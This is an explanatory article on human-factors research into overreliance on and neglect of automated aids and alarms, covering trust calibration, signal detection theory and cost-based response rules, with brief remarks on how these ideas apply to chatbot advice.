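# Misuse and disuse of automation as a model for reliance on AI advice, and where it fails for chatbots

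## Misuse, disuse and trust in automation

Misuse and disuse are terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. A person misuses an automated aid by relying on it when they would do better not to, and disuses it by ignoring or rejecting it when it would help. Researchers developed both ideas by studying cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms, where the aid is usually an alarm, a controller or a recommendation of a word or two. People now also take advice from chatbots, which use large language models to answer typed requests in free-form language over one or more turns. Users can accept a chatbot's wrong answers or dismiss its right ones, so the account of misuse and disuse looks like a natural model for chatbots too. How well it fits depends on how it defines misuse and trust, and on how it explains trust coming to match an aid's accuracy.

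### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of how operators behave around automated equipment. Use is the neutral term for operators choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the equipment or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is rare, even a good alarm can have a low positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true). Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can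 promote both misuse and disuse.

These definitions depend on a standard of correct reliance, which Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) supplied in *A Framework of Automation Use*. A rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so brings the greatest gains or the smallest losses, and ignores it otherwise. Misuse and disuse depart from that rule in opposite directions. An aid's accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether to rely on it, because the person's own judgement may be better or worse. One bad outcome also does not prove misuse. A driver whose own guesses are right 70% of the time is better off following a navigation aid that is right 95% of the time, even though it will sometimes lead to the wrong street.

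### A grounded ship and a distrusted control room

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were some 17 miles from their actual position. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the chain of errors began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and takes no account of wind or current. One second of chirps and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room marked the change. The autopilot's designers had not programmed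 it to detect the switch, so it steered by positions that became steadily less accurate.

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it every hour, but they took each position from the same GPS receiver. They also seem to have counted on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was itself on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass inputs, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system on board, showed the true position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected that buoy. The echo probably came from a buoy marking a wreck.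 The officer on the next watch never saw the second buoy but told the master that he had, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead.

According to the NTSB, the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours. The agency listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with the cruise line's failure to train them and deficiencies in the design of the bridge equipment. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, abuse of automation had contributed to its misuse. The officers had some reason to trust the GPS, which had proved reliable over three and a half years. The NTSB thought this record might have persuaded them that they did not need a second source of position.

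Disuse seldom causes an accident that gets investigated, and its standard example is much less well documented. The example comes from Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), which drew on what Kirkus Reviews described as a ten-year study of eight companies, three of them makers of pulp or paper. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites Zuboff for the case of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits, but it gives no figure for the loss. Zuboff's interviews suggest why workers might have rejected the controllers. One operator recalled judging a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy away from them. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones's close rereading of the book, collects similar passages. Operators felt "a blunt mistrust of the electronic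 data", and one remarked that workers had to know what a number on the screen meant before they could learn to trust the technology. These passages concern computerised work in general, so applying them to the rejected controllers is an inference. If it is right, the operators had lost the cues they would have used to check whether the controllers worked.

Laboratory experiments measure disuse more directly. Dzindolet and colleagues describe studies in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for roughly three quarters of a second each, judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, and only then saw a computer's decision. At the end, students chose whether their own decisions or the computer's would count in ten randomly selected trials, with each correct decision earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had just learned that the computer had done far better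 than they had, 81% chose their own decisions, so ignorance of the computer's record cannot explain the choice. When a similar experiment showed the computer's decision first, misuse outweighed disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this to automation bias, the habit of using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

### Errors of omission and commission

Misuse includes errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice. The Royal Majesty's officers made an error of omission when they took a silent position alarm as evidence that the GPS was working. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with an error of commission. In December 1995 the crew of an airliner descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer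 and selected the first match on the list. That beacon was at Bogotá, dozens of miles behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

The two errors call for different defences. A person can catch a wrong recommendation by examining it. To catch an omission, they must look for problems without being prompted, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them. Human factors researchers make a parallel distinction for alarms between compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and what this report calls reliance on silence, which means taking no action because the alarm is quiet. Disuse can also lead to a missed event, as when a crew ignores a true alarm, but in that case the aid did flag the danger and the crew's error was to reject the warning.

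### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Differences in trust only partly explain why the ship's officers relied on automation too much and the mill's operators too little. Lee and See's review of the research distinguishes trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on an aid's advice or leaving a task to it. They link the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

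Other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators leaned towards manual control when they trusted themselves more than the system, and a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In one of the soldier-spotting experiments, only 23% of the students justified their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. A researcher therefore cannot infer trust directly from whether someone follows or rejects advice, or use a questionnaire about trust to establish what people will do.

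Reliance also affects trust. People trust an aid largely because they have watched it work, and often they can watch it work only by relying on it. An operator who distrusts a pump controller and runs the pump by hand learns nothing more about the controller, so the distrust has no reason to fade. Lee and See argue that this loop can magnify small initial differences in trust until one person relies on the automation for everything and another for nothing. The loop is weaker when users can judge an aid without relying on it. For example, users can see the hits and misses of a system that highlights possible targets on a display even if they ignore the highlights.

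Track record, which Lee and See call performance, is only one ground for trust. People also judge an aid by process, meaning how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and by purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. These grounds need not develop in that order. In one study they cite, operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose started with a high level of trust based on purpose, before they had seen much of what the system could do.

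### Calibration, resolution and specificity

On this account, trust is appropriate when it matches what the aid can do, and Lee and See describe the match with three measures. Suppose an aid that inspects bottles on a production line is right 90% of the time about cracks and 60% of the time about misprinted labels. Suppose also that human inspectors can express their trust as the percentage of the aid's verdicts they expect to be right.

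Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's capability. If an aid is 90% accurate on cracks and 60% accurate on labels, an inspector who expects those rates has calibrated trust. Expecting 80% on labels is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and expecting 70% on cracks is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse.

Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. The aid's accuracy differs by 30 points between the two tasks. If an inspector's trust differs by only 6 points, at 78% for cracks and 72% for labels, resolution is poor. An inspector can have good resolution and still be poorly calibrated. For example, an inspector whose trust is 80% for cracks and 50% for labels recognizes the full 30-point difference but underrates the aid by ten points on both tasks.

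Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. An inspector whose trust has high functional specificity judges the aid separately on cracks and on labels. With low functional specificity, the inspector has a single estimate of the whole machine's accuracy, perhaps 75%. That inspector may still have good resolution in comparing whole machines, and raise the estimate to 85% when an upgrade improves the aid's overall accuracy by ten points, without judging cracks and labels separately.

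Suppose the inspector working alone is right 75% of the time on either task, the two tasks come up equally often, and all mistakes are equally serious. Following the aid on cracks and ignoring it on labels gives (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5% correct. Following it on both tasks gives (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%, and ignoring it on both also gives 75%. An inspector with a single opinion of the aid, correct on average, therefore gains no accuracy from it, whether that opinion leads to following it on both tasks, which is misuse on labels, or ignoring it on both, which is disuse on cracks.

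People can judge the parts of an automated system separately. Lee and See report that in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators dealt with distinct pieces of equipment, though, and Lee and See caution that how finely people distinguish between parts depends on the information they receive and on their goals. Some people also adjust their trust a good deal as an aid's capability changes, while others hardly adjust it at all.

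Specificity has a second dimension, time. If dirt on the camera cuts the aid's accuracy on cracks from 90% to 60%, an inspector with high temporal specificity soon lowers their trust to match. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how trust moves after a fault, and that a time-series model of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. The simplest equation of the kind is

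dT/dt = (A − T) / τ

where T is trust, A is the aid's current accuracy and τ is a time constant, which is small for people who adjust quickly. After the sudden drop from 90% to 60%, trust that began at 90% stands at about 71% when one time constant has passed and at about 64% after two. In the meantime the inspector overtrusts the aid. The equation also assumes that evidence of the new accuracy reaches the person. On the Royal Majesty almost none did, or none that the officers took in, and their trust still reflected the GPS's long record hours after the receiver had lost its satellites.

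### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" in two senses, which are easy to confuse once an aid can state how sure it is. So far, it has meant how well a person's trust matches the aid's accuracy. It can also mean how well stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. This second sense applies to human judgement too, and Lee and See mention earlier research on people whose confidence in their own decisions was miscalibrated. The terms "calibrated trust" and "calibrated confidence" distinguish the two senses.

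An aid's confidence can be calibrated when its user's trust is not, and vice versa. Suppose the bottle inspector's aid is right in 90% of its verdicts on cracks and 60% of its verdicts on labels. If it reports those figures with its verdicts, its confidence is calibrated, but an inspector who treats every verdict as certain overtrusts it. If it reports "99% sure" every time, its confidence is badly calibrated, but an inspector who has learned from experience to ignore that figure, and to expect 90% accuracy on cracks and 60% on labels, has calibrated trust. Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but of little use. If the two tasks come up equally often, an aid that reports "75% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help the inspector tell good verdicts from bad ones.

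### From verdicts to prose

The theory is easy to apply to the bottle aid. The aid has two functions, each verdict is one of two words, and an inspector who later learns the truth about each bottle could count how often the aid was right. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and mix true and false statements on a subject the user has never raised before. Lee and See wrote long before such systems, but research they cite suggests that wording affects acceptance independently of accuracy. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. They also note that people may attribute intentions to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

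Wording is only one of the differences, however. The theory depends on people finding out how an aid performs, and many who ask a chatbot for advice may never learn whether the advice was right. That would weaken the link between accuracy and trust even if the chatbot answered only yes or no. To isolate any effect of language itself, a study would have to test whether reliance follows accuracy in the same way when the advice is prose and people do learn the right answers.

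## How an aid's errors determine when to follow it

Dzindolet and colleagues judge reliance by its gains and losses. For the bottle-inspecting aid, comparing two percentages was enough to apply that standard. Judging reliance on an alarm takes more information, because an alarm can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell signals from background noise, describes both errors. Combined with Bayes' rule and the harm each error does, it shows when ignoring an alarm is disuse and when it is correct.

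### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

A two-state alarm sorts situations into those with an event, such as a fault or a threat, and those without one. Sounding during an event is a hit, and staying silent is a miss. When there is no event, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct silence (most of the literature calls this a "correct rejection"). The hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that set it off, not the share of alarms that are false.

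An alarm sounds when a reading passes a threshold. It makes errors because the same reading can occur with or without an event. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman compare judging a machine's condition from its temperature to guessing whether someone is a man or a woman from a height of 5 feet 6 inches. The measurement is exact, but many men and women are that tall. Signal detection theory usually assumes that readings with and without an event follow two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. The alarm's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations.

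Sensitivity can be worked out from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An alarm with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645), or about 3.3. That is a very good alarm. The aircraft-conflict alert in an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), had a d′ of 1.33.

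Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both, but sensitivity (d′) stays the same. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that sensitivity usually depends on technology, which users can do little to improve, whereas they can easily shift a threshold. Sensitivity also depends on how early the warning has to come. Colcombe (2006) notes in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* that a collision alert that sounded an instant before impact could be right every time, but it would leave the pilot no time to turn away.

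### Predictive values

An alarm's hit rate is the probability that it sounds when there is an event, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it sounds when there isn't one. But the operator knows whether the alarm is sounding and wants to know whether there is an event. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is an event when the alarm is sounding, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no event when it is silent.

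Both follow from Bayes' rule once we know the base rate p, the share of all cases that contain an event. True alarms make up a share pH of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − p)F. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

and the same reasoning for silences gives

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Suppose an alarm has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and events occur in 1% of cases. Among 10,000 cases there are 100 events, of which the alarm catches 95 and misses five. It also sounds in 5% of the 9,900 cases without an event, giving 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. Of the 9,410 cases where it stays silent, it is correct in 9,405, or more than 99.9%.

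The alarm tells events from non-events as well as its d′ suggests, but there are 99 uneventful cases for every event, so false alarms in a small share of those cases outnumber true alarms for nearly all the events. If half of all cases contained an event, 95% of the same alarm's soundings would be true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to cars. Engineers can build collision warnings with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings will be true.

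A manufacturer can therefore state an alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but not a predictive value that will hold wherever customers install it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators, by contrast, can learn the predictive values more or less accurately from experience, but not the underlying technical properties.

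### When an alarm deserves a response

Even an alarm that is usually false may deserve a response if a missed event is bad enough. Let C_miss be the extra cost of leaving an event unanswered rather than responding to it, and C_FA the extra cost of responding when there is no event. Ignoring an alarm then has an expected cost of PPV × C_miss, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − PPV) × C_FA. Responding is better when

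PPV × C_miss > (1 − PPV) × C_FA

which rearranges to

PPV > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Botzer and colleagues credit this comparison of expected values to Joachim Meyer, a co-author. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false response, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The example alarm's 16% is well above that, so the user should respond to every alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off is 1/4, or 25%, and the user should ignore them all.

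Over 10,000 cases, an operator who responds to every alarm makes 495 needless responses and misses five events, while one who ignores every alarm misses all 100. If each needless response counts as a loss of one unit and each miss as a loss of 20, responding loses 595 units and ignoring loses 2,000, so an operator who ignores the alarm is disusing it. If each miss counts as a loss of only three units, responding loses 510 and ignoring loses 300, so ignoring the alarm is correct and the operator who answers every alarm is misusing it. The two losses are equal when a miss is about 5.2 times as bad as a needless response. An observer who counted ignored alarms without knowing how bad each kind of error was could not tell disuse from good judgement.

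An experiment can set those costs exactly. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants could pay $5 to protect themselves against an event that would otherwise cost them $20. To keep the most money on average, a participant should pay for protection when the probability of the event exceeds 5/20, or 25%. This is the same rule, since an unprotected event costs $15 more than a protected one and needless protection costs $5, a ratio of three to one. At that ratio, a participant given the example alarm should ignore it.

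Outside the laboratory, the consequences of errors are often harder to compare. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the general safety alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night. The 2010 blowout killed 11 workers, and the silenced alarm may have added to the number of deaths. If the choice was between broken sleep and lost lives, the cut-off for responding was very low, and it could have been worth responding even to an alarm that was false nearly every time.

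A person who cannot tell one alarm from another should follow either all of them or none, because they all have the same predictive value. Some people instead respond to a proportion of alarms that roughly matches the predictive value, which Manzey and colleagues describe as probability matching. This can make them less accurate. If 80% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as following a false one, a person who follows every alarm is right 80% of the time. One who follows a random 80% of them is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

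Manzey and colleagues treat checking whether an alarm is true as a third option beside complying and ignoring. Suppose a check always reveals the truth, and measure losses in units of one needless response. If each miss is a loss of 20 units, responding to all 590 alarms wastes 495 units, so checking every alarm is better when the loss per check is below 0.84 units. If each miss is a loss of three units, ignoring all the alarms lets through 95 detectable events, a loss of 285 units, so checking is better when the loss per check is below 0.48 units. An operator who is right not to shut down the plant at every alarm may therefore still be wrong not to glance at the gauge. A check is most useful when the predictive value is near the cut-off, because there neither responding nor ignoring is clearly better.

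The base rate also depends partly on the person. A skilled operator prevents many of the events the alarm is meant to detect, so a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) demonstrated this with an example and an experiment. If skill cuts events from 1% of cases to 0.2%, the predictive value of the example alarm drops from 16% to 3.7%. With misses at 20 units, that is below the cut-off of 4.8%, so the skilled operator should ignore an alarm that a less skilled colleague at the same desk should answer.

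### Why compliance and reliance on silence should differ

The calculation so far covers only compliance. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) treats relying on an aid's silence as a separate form of response. Its example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot has to decide what to do when the warning appears and whether its absence is reason enough to do nothing about ice.

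The rule for silence has the same form as the rule for alarms. Doing nothing is better when

NPV > C_miss / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, the operator can rely on the alarm's silence only if it is correct at least 95.2% of the time. The example alarm easily meets that requirement. It can improve decisions only when a miss is between about 5.2 and 1,881 times as bad as a needless response. Below that range the operator should never respond, and above it silence is not reliable enough, so they should always take precautions, whatever the alarm does.

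Neither rule depends on the other's predictive value. If the two values vary separately, false alarms should therefore affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance on silence. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), built aids that met this condition. In one pair, red cues were right 90% of the time in both versions, while green cues were right 75% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Someone looking at a red cue had no reason to treat the two versions differently. Calibrated trust thus requires separate expectations for an alarm and for silence, even if those are the aid's only two outputs.

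People do not keep these expectations fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Someone who knows how often the alarms and the silences are correct would be wrong to trust silence less because of false alarms, but someone who doesn't know can reasonably do so. If they are unsure how well the detector tells events from non-events, a run of false alarms is some evidence that it is poor, and a poor detector also misses events. If they already know how well it does this, the false alarms suggest that its threshold is low, so it misses fewer events and its silence is more trustworthy.

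### Thresholds that ignore the base rate

Wickens and Colcombe's experiments show that a designer who lowers an alert's threshold makes its silences more reliable but its alarms less so. Student pilots watched for aircraft that might come too close, with the help of an alert that was right in 75% of cases at either of two thresholds. At the higher threshold it produced 36 hits, ten misses, ten false alarms and 24 correct silences. By the formulas above, 78% of its alarms and 71% of its silences were right. At the lower threshold it produced 42 hits, four misses, 16 false alarms and 18 correct silences, so 72% of its alarms and 82% of its silences were right. A pilot who knew only the alert's overall accuracy could not have worked out how far to trust an alarm or a silence.

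More than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on conflicting paths. If conflicts made up 1% of cases, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be true at either setting. Predictive values measured in a laboratory do not carry over to a workplace where events are rarer.

The best threshold follows from applying the cost rule to each reading separately. Let β be the number of times likelier a reading is during an event than without one. It is worth sounding the alarm when β exceeds

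β* = [(1 − p) / p] × (C_FA / C_miss)

O'Brien and Feldman give an equivalent formula in terms of payoffs. The threshold is higher when events are rarer and lower when misses are more harmful, so for events that are both rare and serious, as Colcombe notes of aircraft conflicts, these effects oppose each other.

The example alarm's threshold is midway between the two distributions, where β is 1. That would be the best setting if events and non-events were equally common and a miss were as harmful as a needless response. With events in 1% of cases, it is best only if a miss is 99 times as harmful. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the best setting, β*, is 99/20, or about 5. If it is three times as harmful, β* is 33. The table shows what the same detector would do at each setting.

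| Threshold (β) | Best when a miss costs | Hits in 10,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 times a needless response | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| about 5 | 20 times | 88 | 12 | 164 | 35% |
| 33 | 3 times | 72 | 28 | 34 | 68% |

When a miss counts as a loss of 20 units, raising the threshold to its best value reduces the total loss for an operator who follows the alarm from 595 units to about 410. When a miss counts as three units, the operator does best to ignore the alarm at the midway threshold, for a total loss of 300 units. At the higher threshold, the operator should follow every alarm, and the loss drops to about 118. Changing only the threshold turns misleading advice from the same detector into advice worth taking. Designers who neglect the base rate can therefore produce the ignored alarms that Parasuraman and Riley describe,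 and the operators who ignore them may be acting sensibly.

Even a better threshold can leave the predictive value low when events are rare. If events occurred once in 10,000 cases, only about 2% of alarms would be true even at the strictest setting in the table. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. In its experiment, participants mostly responded slowly to warnings with low predictive value, which was essentially optimal given the payoffs.

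Letting users choose the threshold does not always help either. Botzer and colleagues had 72 industrial engineering students set the threshold for a simulated quality-control alarm, knowing the fault rate and the payoffs. Some also saw each setting's hit and false-alarm rates, and others saw its predictive values. No group chose the best thresholds in that experiment or a follow-up, but those who saw predictive values came closest. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) identifies two obstacles: users' strong response to false alarms and the difficulty of collecting the information they would need.

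A graded alarm lets users choose their own threshold. In one version of Wickens and Colcombe's alert, a red border meant a conflict and an amber one meant a possible conflict. At the higher threshold, 30 of 37 red alerts (81%) and 10 of 21 amber alerts (48%) were true. A pilot should act only on red alerts if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, but on both kinds of alert if a miss is twice as harmful. However, the extra level gave the pilots no overall benefit. Chatbot developers face a related choice about how readily a system should guess rather than decline to answer.

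### An alarm and a person in series

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in which an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person examines the evidence, confirms or rejects the alarm, and then acts. They treated the monitor and the person as a single detection system with two noisy detectors. They concluded that this system does not perform best when the alarm's threshold is set, as it usually is, to give the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms.

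Suppose, for example, that an operator checks every alarm, correctly confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, and makes errors unrelated to the alarm's. An event then gets a response only if both the alarm and the operator detect it. With the midway threshold, the alarm catches 95 events, and the operator confirms an average of 85.5 of them, along with 49.5 of the 495 false alarms. If each miss counts as 20 units, the errors total about 340 units, compared with 595 if the operator follows every alarm without checking.

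The threshold that was best for the alarm alone gives 88 hits and 164 false alarms, and following it unchecked produces a loss of about 410 units. Adding the operator raises the loss to about 438, because fewer false alarms remain to weed out and the operator still rejects a tenth of the true ones. The pair does better with the threshold that was worse for the alarm alone. An operator who knew about the stricter setting could compensate by rejecting alarms less readily, which is why Sorkin and Woods found that performance depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold and the operator's strategy interact.

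These figures leave out the work of checking. The midway threshold gives the operator 590 alarms to examine. Its advantage over following the stricter alarm unchecked is about 71 units, and this disappears if each check is more than about an eighth as burdensome as a needless response, or if a busy operator starts checking carelessly. Sorkin and Woods therefore argue that designers should set the alarm with the operator's workload in mind. Wickens and Colcombe summarise Sorkin and Woods's analysis as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

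The example also assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the alarm's. O'Brien and Feldman describe four independent gauges, each with a d′ of 0.649, which together give an ideal observer double that, 1.298. If all four were wired to one faulty sensor, they would still give only 0.649. Sorkin and Woods's model allows for partly overlapping evidence, and Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of overlap in *The effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays* by giving a person and an alarm separate, partly shared or identical information. The more information they shared, the less sensitive the pair became, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. The hourly position checks on the Royal Majesty were an extreme case of this overlap because they used the same receiver as the autopilot.

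## How people respond to false alarms, missed events and visible errors

The best response to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm each kind of error does. Operators rarely know either, so they judge the alarm by the errors they notice. In experiments with simple aids, people usually rely more on a more accurate aid, but they often adjust their reliance too little. They can also respond very differently to two aids that err equally often.

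### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms less often or more slowly, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who did a demanding hand-eye task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

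As in the earlier example with 80% true alarms, matching costs accuracy. When 75% are true and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, a student who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, and one who matches is right only 62.5% of the time. As long as at least half the alarms are true, matching lowers the share of correct responses by

(1 − PPV)(2 × PPV − 1)

compared with answering every alarm. The loss is zero when half the alarms are true, because every strategy is then right half the time. It is 8 percentage points when 90% are true, and it peaks at 12.5 points when exactly 75% are. Alarms that are 25% true produce the same loss, except that the better strategy is to ignore them all. Two of the three rates that Bliss and colleagues chose are therefore the ones at which matching does the most damage.

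The students may have had good reasons that this calculation leaves out. Each response took attention away from the main task, so a student could sensibly answer alarms in quiet moments and skip them in busy ones, which would produce an intermediate response rate.

A group's average reliance can also appear to match an aid's accuracy when few individuals' reliance does. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 university students tracked a moving circle with a joystick while an aid announced "danger" or "safe" about a set of photographs. To check the photographs, they had to leave the tracking display. The aid was right in 70% of its "danger" verdicts and 84% of its "safe" ones, which the students had to discover for themselves. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the average share of verdicts they accepted without checking rose from 29% to 54% for "danger"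 and from 44% to 65% for "safe". Both averages moved towards the aid's accuracy. But in the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students accepted either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of "danger" verdicts without checking, with about half of the 31 in each group.

The students in the low group were not necessarily disusing the aid, since the group would also include anyone who opened the photographs after every warning. Relying more on the aid helped mainly by freeing attention for the tracking task. Tracking scores rose by almost 30% during the session, while scores for spotting threats hardly changed.

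Being able to check an alarm also weakens the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. Participants who could not check left many alarms unanswered when few were true. Those who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. When the researchers made participants' other task harder, they went back to ignoring alarms. Some ignored alarms therefore reflect a decision about how to use limited time rather than a loss of trust.

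### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Meyer's distinction implies that people should keep separate expectations for alarms and for silence. If they did, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues built two aids to test this. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures. Both were right 60% of the time. With the first, 56% of alarms and every silence were correct. With the second, every alarm and 56% of silences were correct. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show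 whether they had responded correctly.

Misses had the selective effect that the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect aid. When the aid was silent, they watched the gauge closely and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms hurt performance more broadly. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to respond to failures. They also tracked the ball less well during silences than students with the perfect aid did, apparently because they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Although their aid never missed a failure, it made them worse at detecting failures, with a sensitivity of 2.04, against 3.03 for students with no aid.

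In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures. Pilots with no aid spent 13% of their looking time on the system gauges. A perfect aid cut this to about 6%, while a miss-prone aid raised it to about 19%. With a false-alarm-prone aid it was 11%, only slightly less than with no aid, although that aid missed only one failure in ten. During busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds with either of the other aids. They then spent about seven more seconds checking that the alert was true.

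This asymmetry may arise because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error immediately, but may learn of a miss much later or never. Dixon and colleagues suggest that these visible errors may lower trust in the whole aid. They also note that their false-alarm-prone aid interrupted people more often, which could disrupt the other task even if trust did not change.

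In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. The two kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. Participants complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. This is close to the pattern the theory predicts, and it suggests that false alarms did wider damage in earlier experiments partly because they were more noticeable than misses.

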